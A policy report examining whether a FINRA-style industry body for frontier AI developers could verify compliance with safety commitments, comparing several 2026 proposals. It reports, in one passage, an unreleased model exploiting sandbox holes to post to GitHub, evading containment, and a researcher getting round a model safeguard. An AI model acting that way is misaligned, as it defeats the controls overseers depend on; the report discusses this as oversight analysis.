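# Whether a self-regulatory organization for frontier AI developers could credibly verify compliance

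## How securities self-regulation works and what credible verification requires

A self-regulatory organization (SRO) is a private body that writes and enforces rules for its own industry. In US securities law, an SRO works under a government agency that approves its rules and can overturn its decisions. The best-known example is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a not-for-profit organization funded by stockbrokers that polices them day to day under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Congress has set up similar bodies for futures trading, the reliability of the electricity grid and horse racing (Thomas, 2026, *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*).

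Support for a self-regulatory body for artificial intelligence grew quickly in July 2026, after Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed one in an essay (Kahn, 2026, *A FINRA for AI?*). It would oversee frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. These companies have published promises about how they will handle dangerous models. Could a body funded by these companies find out whether they keep those promises, report when they do not, and ensure that broken promises have consequences?

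### What a developer promises

Developers make these promises in safety frameworks, which are published policies where each developer specifies which dangerous capabilities it tests its models for, what level of capability counts as dangerous, and what safeguards it will apply at each level. Most of the commitments are conditional. If a model turns out to have a certain capability, the company will take certain precautions before it goes further.

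The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework contains a commitment of this form. One of its thresholds, called High, covers models that could meaningfully help someone with only a basic technical background make a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI commits not to deploy a model that reaches this threshold until safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm.

To check that sentence, an outsider would have to establish whether OpenAI ran the tests, whether the tests were good enough to bring out the capability if the model had it, and which side of the threshold the result fell on. The outsider would also have to establish whether the safeguards were working on the day of release and whether they were sufficient. OpenAI, or testers it has chosen, produces nearly all the evidence, and OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision. The outsider sees the released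 model and whatever the company has written about it.

A company's assurances can be unreliable even when it isn't dishonest. A finding that a model has reached High delays the company and costs it money, and a word like "sufficiently" leaves room for judgement, which the company has to make while its competitors are shipping products. The company may also not know that it has failed to comply. For example, one team may skip a test or another may misconfigure a filter without the people who sign the public statement finding out. Even a developer that keeps every promise has something to gain from a checker whom others believe, because its assurances read the same as those of a developer that doesn't.

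An episode from July 2026 illustrates the difficulty. OpenAI disclosed in a blog post, which Kahn summarized, that a powerful unreleased model had got round several of its guardrails during internal testing. In one case the model spent an hour finding and exploiting holes in its sandbox, a test environment cut off from the wider internet, to post a result on the code-sharing site GitHub. OpenAI responded as one would hope, by pausing the model's deployment and developing new safeguards. But the account is entirely OpenAI's, and someone who has only the blog post cannot tell whether there were other episodes or whether the new safeguards work. Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer and scientific director of the nonprofit LawZero, responded to Hassabis's proposal by asking for independent audits of whether companies had met the new body's standards.

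### The securities model in one pass

The section of the U.S. Code headed *Registration and regulation of brokers and dealers* makes it unlawful for a registered broker or dealer to trade most securities unless it belongs to a registered securities association, such as FINRA. The law excepts firms that trade only on an exchange they belong to, and the SEC can grant exemptions. A typical broker who dislikes FINRA's rules therefore cannot resign and stay in business. A statutory mandate is a law that compels firms to join such a body, obey its rules and admit its examiners.

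FINRA then writes the rules, with comments from member firms and investors. With limited exceptions, a rule takes effect only once the SEC has approved it. The U.S. Code's *Registration, responsibilities, and oversight of self-regulatory organizations* also requires an SRO to enforce its rules against its members unless it has a reasonable justification for not doing so. A neighbouring section requires an association to have the capacity to enforce its rules before it can register.

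An examination is an inspection of a member's records, systems and staff, and FINRA's main tool for gaining access to them is its Rule 8210. FINRA's *Information and Testimony Requests* explains that the rule lets FINRA staff inspect and copy a member's books, records and accounts. Members and the people who work for them must also answer questions wherever they are in the world, as FINRA repeated in *Compliance With Information and Testimony Requests* (2025). Refusal is a violation in its own right, as the SEC noted in an order on the rule. FINRA can therefore punish a firm for hiding records without proving what was in them. Otherwise, a firm with something serious to hide would do best to hide the records and risk being caught.

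If FINRA concludes that a firm or individual has broken the rules and should face formal discipline, its enforcement department files a complaint and a three-person panel hears the case. FINRA's *Adjudications & Decisions* describes the procedure. A hearing officer employed by FINRA chairs the panel, and the other two members come mainly from a pool of current and former industry committee members. The panel consults published guidelines on sanctions and explains its decision in writing. The losing side can appeal to FINRA's National Adjudicatory Council, and FINRA does not enforce the sanction while that appeal is pending. The firm or individual can then appeal to the SEC, and after that to a federal court. The heaviest sanction for a firm is expulsion. Since few brokers can do business outside FINRA, expulsion may amount to exclusion from the securities industry, according to the Cato Institute,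 a libertarian think tank.

All this takes a large organization. FINRA had 3,184 member firms in 2025, of which 2,832 were small and 155 were large (Sokobin, *Four Insights From FINRA's 2026 Industry Snapshot*, 2026). It had about 3,700 employees at the end of that year, down from about 4,200 a year earlier after a voluntary buyout (FINRA, *2025 Annual Financial Report*, 2026). That is a little more than one employee per member firm. Its 2026 budget projects operating expenses of $1,224 million and operating revenues of $1,623 million, with most of the revenue coming from member fees (FINRA, *2026 Annual Budget Summary*, 2026).

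FINRA imposed $74.2 million in fines in 2025, according to its *Report on Use of 2025 Fine Monies*. (The annual financial report gives $77.6 million because it includes $3.4 million of disgorgement, improper gains that offenders had to surrender.) The fines equal about one cent for every hundred dollars of the industry's revenue that year, which Sokobin puts at $776.8 billion. FINRA leaves fines out of its operating budget, so it does not depend on them to pay its staff.

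For the same year, FINRA reports 970 risk-based examinations of member firms, fewer than one for every three members, and more than 6,500 examinations or investigations "for cause". It expelled one firm and suspended four, and it barred 187 individuals and suspended 235. Nearly all the sanctions that remove someone from the business therefore fell on individuals rather than firms. These figures count activity and do not measure how well the system works. The low number of firms suspended or expelled could mean that brokers behave well or that examiners miss most of what goes on. Telling which is true would require knowing how many breaches there were to find.

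### Five steps from a breach to its correction

Suppose, then, that a frontier developer has broken a commitment in its safety framework. For an industry body to put the matter right, five things have to happen in order:

1. Coverage: the developer is subject to the body's rules.
2. Access: the body's examiners can see the evidence that bears on the commitment.
3. Detection: having seen the evidence, they recognize the breach.
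4. Disclosure: having recognized it, the body says so to people outside the developer and outside its own offices.
5. Consequence: something follows that corrects the breach.

This list is a tool for comparing institutions that otherwise look very different, and it does not come from any statute or proposal. In this report, verification is credible when an outsider has reason to believe that all five steps hold. For brokers, the membership law provides coverage and Rule 8210 provides access. Examiners and FINRA's surveillance of trading detect violations. FINRA publishes disciplinary decisions that name the firms and people concerned, and its panels impose sanctions, backed by the SEC.

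Each step presupposes the ones before it. An examiner cannot recognize a breach in records she has never seen, and a body cannot disclose what its examiners have missed. So the chance attached to each step should be a conditional one: the chance of detection, for instance, is the chance that examiners spot the breach given that the developer is covered and that they have seen the evidence. By the ordinary rule for chains of conditional probabilities, the chance that the body corrects a given breach is the product:

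P(correction) = P(coverage) × P(access) × P(detection) × P(disclosure) × P(consequence)

where every term after the first is conditional on all the earlier steps having succeeded.

Suppose, for illustration, that coverage is 0.9, access 0.8, detection 0.5, disclosure 0.7 and consequence 0.6. Of 1,000 breaches, covered developers commit 900. Examiners get to the evidence in 720 of those cases and recognize a breach in 360. The body discloses 252, and a consequence corrects about 151. The overall rate is about 15% (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.151), even though none of the five rates looks hopeless on its own and a body that could claim them might well describe itself as working reasonably well.

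If better methods raise detection from 0.5 to 0.9 and nothing else changes, the product rises to about 27%, a large improvement that still leaves nearly three in four breaches uncorrected. Perfect coverage would instead raise the original 15% only to about 17%, because coverage was already good. The product can never be higher than its lowest factor, so a body whose examiners recognize half of the breaches they see will correct at most half of all breaches, however strong its legal powers. Avoiding a single bad step is not enough either, because five steps at 0.9 each give only 59%. To correct nine in ten breaches, the body would need all five steps at about 0.98.

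The same arithmetic shows that a clean report from a weak verifier can tell the public very little, even if the verifier is honest. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 30% chance that a certain member has broken a commitment, and the body then investigates and reports no breach. With access, detection and disclosure at 0.8, 0.5 and 0.7, the body would have reported a real breach only 28% of the time. Assuming it never reports a breach that did not happen, the clean report should lower the outsider's estimate only to about 24%. With detection at 0.9, the estimate would fall to about 18%.

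The calculation shows that one weak step limits the whole process and that strength elsewhere cannot make up for it. It does not show how well any actual body would perform, because the real values are unknown for frontier AI and mostly unknown for brokers. Its simplifications also bias the result in different directions. The product understates the chance that a breach is corrected, because a whistleblower, a journalist or the developer's own staff may bring about a correction without the body's involvement. A body may also settle a problem quietly, and FINRA has a Rapid Remediation Program that helps firms fix potentially systemic issues through informal resolution. The five-step test counts a quiet settlement as a failure of disclosure even though the problem may be gone. This is harsh on the body, but it is fair to count it that way because outsiders have learned nothing.

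A breach that goes on for years gives examiners several chances to catch it, so they are more likely to catch it over the whole period than at any one inspection. When a developer releases a dangerous model without the promised safeguards, the only chance that counts may be the one before release. The formula also gives all breaches equal weight. If the 15% that a body corrects are mostly late paperwork, it has achieved much less than if they are mostly missing safeguards.

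### Where frontier AI departs from the model

Securities self-regulation works because of features that frontier AI mostly lacks. The Cato Institute argues that Congress "cannot copy and paste FINRA into the AI context", mainly on the constitutional ground that a private body able to keep a company's model off the market would be using something very close to government power. The two industries also differ in practical ways.

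One difference from securities is the number of firms. If membership depended on having trained a model with at least 10^26 computing operations, the threshold Thomas suggests for now, only a handful of models on the market would qualify. An examiner who has seen hundreds of brokers has a fair idea of what an ordinary one looks like, but an examiner with only a handful of developers to compare would have little basis for judging what is ordinary.

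The two industries also produce different kinds of evidence. Brokers' trades are recorded with a price, a time and a customer, and FINRA processes an average of 884.9 billion market events a day. Examiners can specify in advance what many violations will look like in this data. Tests of whether an AI model could help someone make a pathogen give results that vary with the tester's skill, and whether a safeguard is "sufficient" is partly a matter of opinion. Some of the material is also dangerous in itself, and Thomas expects examiners to need security clearances for sensitive cyber and biological testing.

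Thomas thinks compulsory membership and binding rules require legislation. He would build the supervising agency out of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests frontier models. CAISI is part of a standards institute that has no regulatory role.

| | Brokers under FINRA | Frontier AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Number of members | 3,184 firms in 2025 | A handful |
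| Kind of evidence | Trades, accounts and other records in largely standard form | Model tests, training records and judgements about whether safeguards suffice |
| Secrecy | Examiners may inspect and copy members' books | Trade secrets, plus test material that could help an attacker |
| Mandate | Federal law makes membership a condition of most trading | No federal law compels membership |
| Backstop | The SEC can overrule FINRA, sanction it or act directly | No agency with comparable powers; CAISI is a candidate |

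## The proposals for an industry-run AI safety body

In 2023, well before the FINRA proposals of 2026, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum to promote safety research and shared good practice. Representatives of the member companies make up its operating board. The Forum does not inspect or discipline its members, so outsiders cannot tell from a company's membership whether it has followed its safety framework.

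Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, proposed a stronger scheme in April 2025, in which private bodies authorized by government would certify developers that chose to take part. Those developers would gain protection from some lawsuits over what customers did with their models. A company that fears large and unpredictable damages might accept a good deal of scrutiny for that protection. The incentive would be much weaker for a developer that expects to win its lawsuits, and absent for one that expects to fail certification.

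In April 2026 Thomas proposed an SRO closer to the securities model, with a government supervisor and a law making membership compulsory. In June Google, one of the companies such a body would police, published a white paper arguing for a body it called FARO.

### Why the companies wanted a regulator

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary government review of the most capable models before release, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*. The same month, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick took the much harsher step of putting two new Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, under export controls days after their launch.

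TechCentral, a South African technology news site, reports that Amazon researchers had got round one of Fable 5's safeguards. In Anthropic's account, they just asked the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The model identified vulnerabilities and in one case wrote code to exploit them. Anthropic disputed how serious this was and showed that less capable rival models could do the same, but it had to switch off both models worldwide overnight. It restored them two weeks later, after a negotiation that it said had no rules or playbook. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported that OpenAI then made significant changes to its Sol model at the government's request before releasing it. Both companies called the government's moves excessive.

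These events explain much of the industry's sudden enthusiasm. A company that has just lost its best product overnight reasonably wants a test with known criteria that it can pass before launch. That is different from wanting someone to check whether it keeps its promises. A body could give developers all the predictability they ask for and still be poor at detecting broken promises.

### Hassabis's standards body

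In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published on 14 July, Hassabis argued that artificial general intelligence, a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the brain, was "probably only a few short years away". He called for a US-led "standards body" similar to FINRA. The proposed body could also coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if the dangers grew. Hassabis had spent months briefing the administration, rival laboratories and European officials before he published. He told Axios, in *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), that it was time for a more "systematic" approach.

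Industry would provide most of the funding, because the body would need to pay for scarce technical talent and for the computing power to run large-scale tests. The US government would back the body. Independent technical experts would hold a majority on the board, according to TechCentral, alongside representatives of industry, government and the open-source community.

Frontier models would be identified by a set of benchmarks, and any company that made one would become a "frontier lab". Start-ups and academic groups would be exempt. A frontier lab would share each new model with the body "up to 30 days before release". The body would write the test protocols and work with federal agencies and the US national laboratories on national security tests. It would test for dangerous capabilities in cyberattack and biology, and for deception and other risks from models that act on their own. After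 release, the lab would work with the body to fix any critical vulnerabilities.

Participation would be voluntary at first. Hassabis wrote that formalization "could quickly follow" once the protocol had proved "effective and robust". Frontier models would then have to pass before deployment in the US market, regardless of their country of origin or whether their developers published the parameters. Until then, Hassabis expected companies to take part for the prestige, since an invitation to submit a model would mark its developer as important. He wanted the body running before the end of 2026.

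The plan leaves several questions open. "Up to 30 days" sets only a maximum, so a lab that handed over a model two days before launch would comply. Hassabis did not say who would decide whether the protocol was robust enough to become compulsory, or what would happen if the labs and the government disagreed about this. TechCentral lists enforcement and China's participation among the unresolved issues.

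The body would also test models against its own protocol rather than check whether developers had kept their promises. A company could pass even if it had skipped evaluations it committed to in its safety framework and overridden its own safety staff. The plan comes closest to examining the companies themselves where it addresses their internal conduct. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety* reports that frontier labs should publish technical details, keep their internal security up to standard, vet key personnel and give safety research adequate resources, but Hassabis would only have labs "encouraged" to do these things. A review before release also would not have reached the model that escaped OpenAI's sandbox in July, because OpenAI was still testing it internally.

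One argument for the plan is that a direct test of a model does not depend on a company's paperwork. If a model with all its safeguards switched on still helps a tester plan a biological attack, the tester has found the most important problem, whether or not anyone broke a promise. There is also a case for making the tests voluntary at first, because nobody has yet run such a protocol at scale. A flawed compulsory test would keep harmless models off the market or officially approve dangerous ones. SiliconANGLE describes the voluntary phase as a way to inform a formal protocol that could later become mandatory.

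Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the Federal Communications Commission now at the Brookings Institution, was unconvinced. He argued that international financial standards bodies such as the Basel banking committee worked because those who ignored them faced a real penalty. Under voluntary compliance, he said, "the outcome is only a suggestion, not a standard". Hassabis would presumably answer that the voluntary phase is temporary, but it has no end date, and the labs that would fund the body during that phase also have the most to lose when it ends.

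Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI all spoke well of the plan within about a day, although Musk called it only "a good starting point for discussions". Soon afterwards, in August, Hassabis gave up running Google's AI efforts. He is now chair of Google DeepMind, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026), and intends to spend more time on policy.

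### The Treasury plan and the order that stalled

A similar plan inside the government became public within a week of Hassabis's essay. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a proposal for an independent regulator that would report to the SEC, as FINRA does, according to anonymous sources cited by Claims Journal. They said that the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, was reviewing the plan, that Trump had not yet seen it and that it could still change. The plan would give both Wall Street and Silicon Valley a larger role in setting safety standards. Banks were worried about AI-assisted cyberattacks, and AI companies were tired of improvised interventions.

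In theory, this was the closest of the government's ideas to the securities model, because it included a supervisor. But it was unclear who would pay for the regulator, what it would assess, or what part the SEC would play in overseeing AI companies. A White House official confirmed only that the administration was considering several proposals.

The White House drafted an executive order for a regulator run jointly by government and industry, but the draft stalled. It was separate from the order Trump signed on 2 June, and it is not clear whether it was Bessent's plan in legal form. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the draft failed to win enough support within the administration. *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, by 李 for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, attributes the stall to public opposition from Mark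 Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Both accounts may be right, since opposition from two such prominent executives could easily have made the draft lose support within the administration.

The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government got further involved, and it promised nothing in return. Those hoping for a body like FINRA had wanted the reverse order, with the government acting before the companies settled the rules.

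### SAFA, the body the companies planned for themselves

OpenAI said on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, and that the idea came from Hassabis's proposal. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) also reported that, two days before OpenAI's statement, Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, had accused the dominant American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety.

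On 24 September, the technology news outlet The Information published *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Citing people familiar with the matter, it reported that the three companies meant to go ahead "without government oversight" and hoped to launch the body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), by the end of the year or early in 2027. OpenAI's statement confirms that the companies were working together on such a body, but the name, functions and timetable all come from unnamed sources.

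李 gives the fullest account of what SAFA would do:

- support testing of models by third parties before deployment;
- set rules for how developers report safety and security incidents;
- spell out how the laboratories should carry out the safety commitments they have already made voluntarily;
- set qualifications for independent auditors and the organizations that employ them.

The item about voluntary commitments matters most for verifying compliance. Hassabis's essay centred on testing models, whereas SAFA would define what developers must do to keep their own promises. If it did this well, it could make commitments that rely on vague words like "sufficiently" easier to check. Someone would still have to do the checking, and the planned system of qualifications suggests that much of it would fall to auditors rather than SAFA's own staff. The usefulness of an auditor's findings would then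 depend on the terms on which the auditor worked. It is not yet public whether auditors would report to SAFA or to the developer paying them, or whether anyone else would see their reports.

SAFA's planners had not settled whether it would test models itself. CAISI already does some of this work, but some members of the working group doubted that it had the resources for the increasingly complex tests that frontier models need, and they wanted SAFA to add its own. The planners also had not decided how SAFA and CAISI would divide the testing or what the membership rules would be. Meta and many open-weight developers were not expected to be in the first round of assessments, though SAFA's standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough.

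The working group had discussed candidates for chief executive, chair and scientific adviser, including Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state; Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden; and Sriram Krishnan, who was a senior AI adviser to Trump until June and had told the *Financial Times* that "there will not be an FDA for AI". The possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, who founded the evaluation nonprofit METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and advises CAISI. The group had not yet approached some of these people, so the list is better evidence of the image the companies wanted than of who would run the body.

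Stan reports that the companies took FINRA as their model, but SAFA as described would have neither a government supervisor nor a statutory mandate. Stan writes that its enforcement powers "have not been set out". It would be a self-regulatory organization in the ordinary sense, but not as US securities law uses the term. 李 relays a more general complaint, made to The Information by someone who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum, that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by creating an institution, which does not necessarily solve the problem.

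As of 4 December 2026, SAFA's launch is unconfirmed. An aggregator page stated in early October that it had formally launched, but there is no known announcement from Google, OpenAI or Anthropic to support this, and the plan reported only days earlier was to launch at the end of the year at the earliest.

### The White House Accord and its December deadlines

While SAFA was taking shape, the administration produced its own agreement, now called the White House Accord. Trump brought technology executives to the White House to sign it on 29 September. The signatories were Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, according to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*. The leaders of two of these companies had opposed the draft executive order.

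The accord is 308 words long, according to the Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls* (2026). Under it, advanced laboratories should follow safety protocols and set up internal teams to monitor their own progress. It also encourages them to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. Trump described the accord as "almost a constitution" and "morally binding", but it is voluntary and has no formal enforcement mechanism. David Robinson, who had recently resigned as a leader of OpenAI's safety team, called it "no substitute for hard law" and pointed out that the time between generations of models is now "measured in weeks".

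The Super Intelligence Force, a task force named after the administration's preferred term for AI, oversees the accord. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that the task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period for working out how the government should handle the technology. That period ends on 12 February 2027. The task force also asked the president's science advisers for a report on AI risk covering three subjects, one of which is "model control and accountability".

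According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), the defence undersecretary Emil Michael, one of the task force's vice chairs, is to build a system for laboratories to give the government early warning of hacks, jailbreaks and similar problems. This could overlap with SAFA's planned rules on incident reports. The task force's leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate late notification or "a failure to take responsibility". The first official meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules, so it is unclear what they would do to a company that ignored the warning.

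The accord had no timetable for two months. On 3 December the task force met the signatories, with SpaceX attending in place of xAI, and they agreed on dates. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a description of the dates as deadlines for four central goals of a "nonbinding accord". CNA reports the terms from the White House's statement.

By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models. By the same date, it is to announce a process for internal controls, which should monitor the models' alignment and prevent them from getting into digital systems in unexpected ways. By 31 January 2027, each company is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and "will aim to have" an independent committee of its board meet to review its compliance with the accord.

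The deadlines improve on the original text. They make it possible to say when a company is late, and an outsider can in principle confirm whether it has hired an auditor. But the sequence is odd, because companies must hire auditors by the end of December, a month before the minimum standards have to be in place. An auditor may therefore start work with nothing definite to audit against. If SAFA keeps to its timetable, the companies will probably also have chosen their auditors before SAFA has set the qualifications for the role.

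Even if every company meets every deadline, the accord creates no common body or standard. Each company writes its own controls, hires its own auditor and asks a committee of its own board whether it has complied. The terms CNA reports don't require anyone to publish the auditor's or committee's findings. An outsider may therefore be able to confirm in February that OpenAI has an auditor without being able to learn what the auditor found.

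Some of this was already under way. In October OpenAI said it was "actively finalizing contracts" with outside safety assessors. It had just fired three employees, two of whom believed they were fired for communicating with such evaluators. OpenAI disputed that and said they had broken its rules on sensitive information.

### Rival designs

In a June essay, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed a federal agency that would be stronger than an industry body. It would be modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration and have statutory power to block unsafe models. *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (Axios, July 2026) compared his ideas with those of Altman and Hassabis and found that the three broadly agreed. They all wanted outside tests before release, a body that could certify compliance and limit access to dangerous systems, and the United States to take the lead. According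 to Axios, they differed mainly on "who holds the authority".

A federal agency with a statute behind it could order a company to hand over records and could stop a release, while an industry body without a statute can only do what its members have agreed to let it do. Hassabis wanted industry money because good testers and computing power are expensive. As reported, SAFA would have industry funding, as FINRA does, but not FINRA's legal authority.

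Anthropic nevertheless joined the work on SAFA, and by September Amodei was asking for measures that did not have to wait for an agency. According to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026), his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for outside evaluators with permanent access to each developer, coordination among laboratories on common safety standards, and coordination between democratic and authoritarian governments. He also asked for a narrow antitrust waiver to let the laboratories coordinate. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, replied that he was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek such exemptions while they lobby for new regulation, and he warned that it could look like "moat digging". His view carries extra weight because he is also a leader of the Super Intelligence Force. Even if an industry body never seeks his approval, it may need him not to object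 to its members meeting to agree on common standards.

OpenAI argues in *A blueprint for a federal framework* that many parts of such a framework already exist. Developers work with CAISI on evaluations before deployment and have signed up to the European Union's code of practice, and California, New York and Illinois have begun to develop similar approaches in state law. Building on CAISI would be faster than setting up a new office. OpenAI was backing this government-centred design while it helped to plan SAFA, a private body that would have no government oversight. The two plans are compatible if SAFA is a stopgap, but harder to reconcile if the companies come to treat it as a replacement for a government system.

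The FRONTIER Act would rely on several independent verification organizations instead of one industry body. Senator Maria Cantwell has proposed another framework. On 13 October, about 400 scientists, including Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, called for an international body to set containment standards for AI systems with advanced cyber capabilities and to keep a register of serious incidents that would eventually be made public. They considered voluntary industry commitments insufficient.

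The table compares the designs whose main features are public. "Open" means that the available accounts leave the matter unsettled.

| Design | Who funds it | Who governs it | Who must join | What it checks | Who can punish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis's standards body | Mostly industry | A board with an independent majority | Nobody at first; later, anyone deploying a frontier model in the US | Dangerous capabilities of models before release | Open; failing the test would eventually bar a model from the US market |
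| Treasury plan | Open | An independent regulator reporting to the SEC | Open | Safety of models; the kind of assessment is open | Open, including the SEC's role |
| SAFA, as reported | Open | Open; a working group is planning it | Nobody | Open whether it tests models itself; sets standards for tests, incident reports, commitments and auditors | Open |
| White House Accord | Each company hires its own auditor | Each company's board, with a federal task force overseeing the accord | Nobody; six companies signed | Each company's internal controls and model safety | Nobody |
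| Amodei's federal agency | Open | The federal government | Developers, by law | Safety of models | The agency, by blocking a model |

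## Who is bound when no statute compels membership

An industry body with no statute behind it could examine only the developers that agreed to join, and only while they remained members. Brokers, by contrast, must belong to FINRA to trade with the public, and a firm cannot rewrite a FINRA rule that it is about to break. A firm also cannot escape an examination by resigning, because FINRA's by-laws keep former members within its jurisdiction for two years.

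SAFA, as reported, would have none of these holds over its members. A developer could stay out, or resign if examiners made an unwelcome request. It could also amend its own safety framework without anyone else's consent and then comply fully with the amended version. The voluntary promises AI developers have made since 2023 offer some evidence of how likely this is.

### How developers have kept their promises

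In July 2023 the White House announced eight voluntary commitments by leading AI companies, including commitments to outside testing and to the security of model weights, the numerical parameters that make up a trained model. Sixteen companies eventually signed. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues scored all 16 by applying a detailed rubric to each company's public disclosures. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was 52%. For the security of model weights, the average was only 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

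Because the researchers counted only public behaviour, a company with excellent security that it never described would also have scored zero. Two years after the promise, outsiders therefore could not tell whether the 11 companies that scored zero had protected their weights.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, publishes a broader assessment called the AI Safety Index. For the December 2025 edition, a panel of outside experts graded eight companies on 35 indicators. Anthropic and OpenAI did best, with a C+ each. No company got better than a D for existential safety, which covers plans for keeping control of systems far more capable than today's. The grades are expert opinions about a company's practices as a whole, so a poor grade does not mean the company broke a particular promise.

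Lateness is easier to judge. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its model card, the document that reports a model's safety tests, about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a safety report. xAI published a draft safety framework in February 2025, promised a revised version within three months and missed the deadline. It released Grok 4 in July without a safety report and published one in August.

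Google had labelled its release experimental, and OpenAI said GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. Both arguments may be reasonable, but each company decided for itself whether its promise applied.

Publishing a report on time is a small burden for a developer compared with stopping work on a model. Earlier versions of Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The company reasoned that if a careful developer stops alone, less careful ones take the lead, which may leave the world no safer.

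This is a serious argument, and Anthropic made the change openly. It is also a good argument for compulsory membership, because no developer would fall behind by stopping if all had to stop at the same point. But the change is awkward for anyone checking compliance, because an examiner could have reported a breach of the pledge if Anthropic had gone ahead without adequate safeguards in January, while the same conduct in March might have complied with the policy. A voluntary body could ask members to give notice before they weaken a framework, but a member that disliked the condition could leave.

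### What happened in the chemical industry

The closest test of an industry programme without sanctions is Responsible Care, which the US chemical industry's main trade association created after a 1984 gas leak in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members had to adopt its codes on pollution and safety, but for many years the association neither required outside audits nor punished members that ignored the codes.

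*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared the toxic emissions of members' plants with those of other chemical plants between 1987 and 1996. Members did not reduce their emissions faster than non-members, and some evidence suggested they did so more slowly. Heavier polluters were also more likely to join. King and Lenox attributed the result to opportunism, since a firm could benefit from the reputation of membership without doing the work and would not be expelled.

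*Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) reached a harsher conclusion, estimating that joining Responsible Care raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% relative to comparable plants outside the programme. But when the same economists studied industrial accidents, they found that the programme reduced them by about 69%. One plausible explanation is that an explosion wrecks the firm's own plant, while pollution mostly harms other people. If so, a voluntary AI body might do well at stopping the theft of model weights, which every developer wants to prevent anyway, but would probably do worse at making a company delay a profitable model for the public's sake.

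Both pollution studies cover years before the association began to require outside certification in the mid-2000s, so their results apply best to a pledge that nobody audits. SAFA's planned system of qualified auditors could make it stronger than the original Responsible Care, provided that members face consequences for failing an audit.

### Developers outside the membership

Thomas concedes that his membership threshold of 10^26 operations measures the scale of training rather than what a model can do, and he expects a capability test to replace it. Under his plan, the government supervisor would update the threshold, since incumbents would have an interest in setting it to suit themselves. The supervisor could also designate individual companies that had plainly arranged their affairs to stay below the threshold.

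SAFA has no supervisor to do this. According to 李, SAFA would itself write the standards and benchmarks that decide which models need assessment. But it could not make Meta, or the open-weight developers left out of its first round, submit a model later, however capable their models became. Meta's absence also reflects its position on coordination, as well as the capability of its models. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) notes that Zuckerberg has rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards, and his company thinks each developer should answer for its own products.

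Voluntary schemes tend to end up with different members. Ten AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Cohere, have signed the "Paris call for AI safety and security", along with Canada and five other governments. They agreed to permit some independent testing, give early warning of dangers and shut systems down when things go wrong. Google, Meta and the US and Chinese governments did not sign, according to BetaKit, a Canadian technology news site. Google is planning SAFA, while Meta signed the White House Accord but has not joined SAFA. Only Anthropic and OpenAI are known to take part in all three efforts.

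Cohere signed even though its chief executive had accused the big American laboratories of forming a cartel. In eNCA's *AI giants pursue self-regulation as safety fears mount* (2026), he describes the dispute as one over who writes the rules and who gets to take part. He evidently did not object to safety commitments as such.

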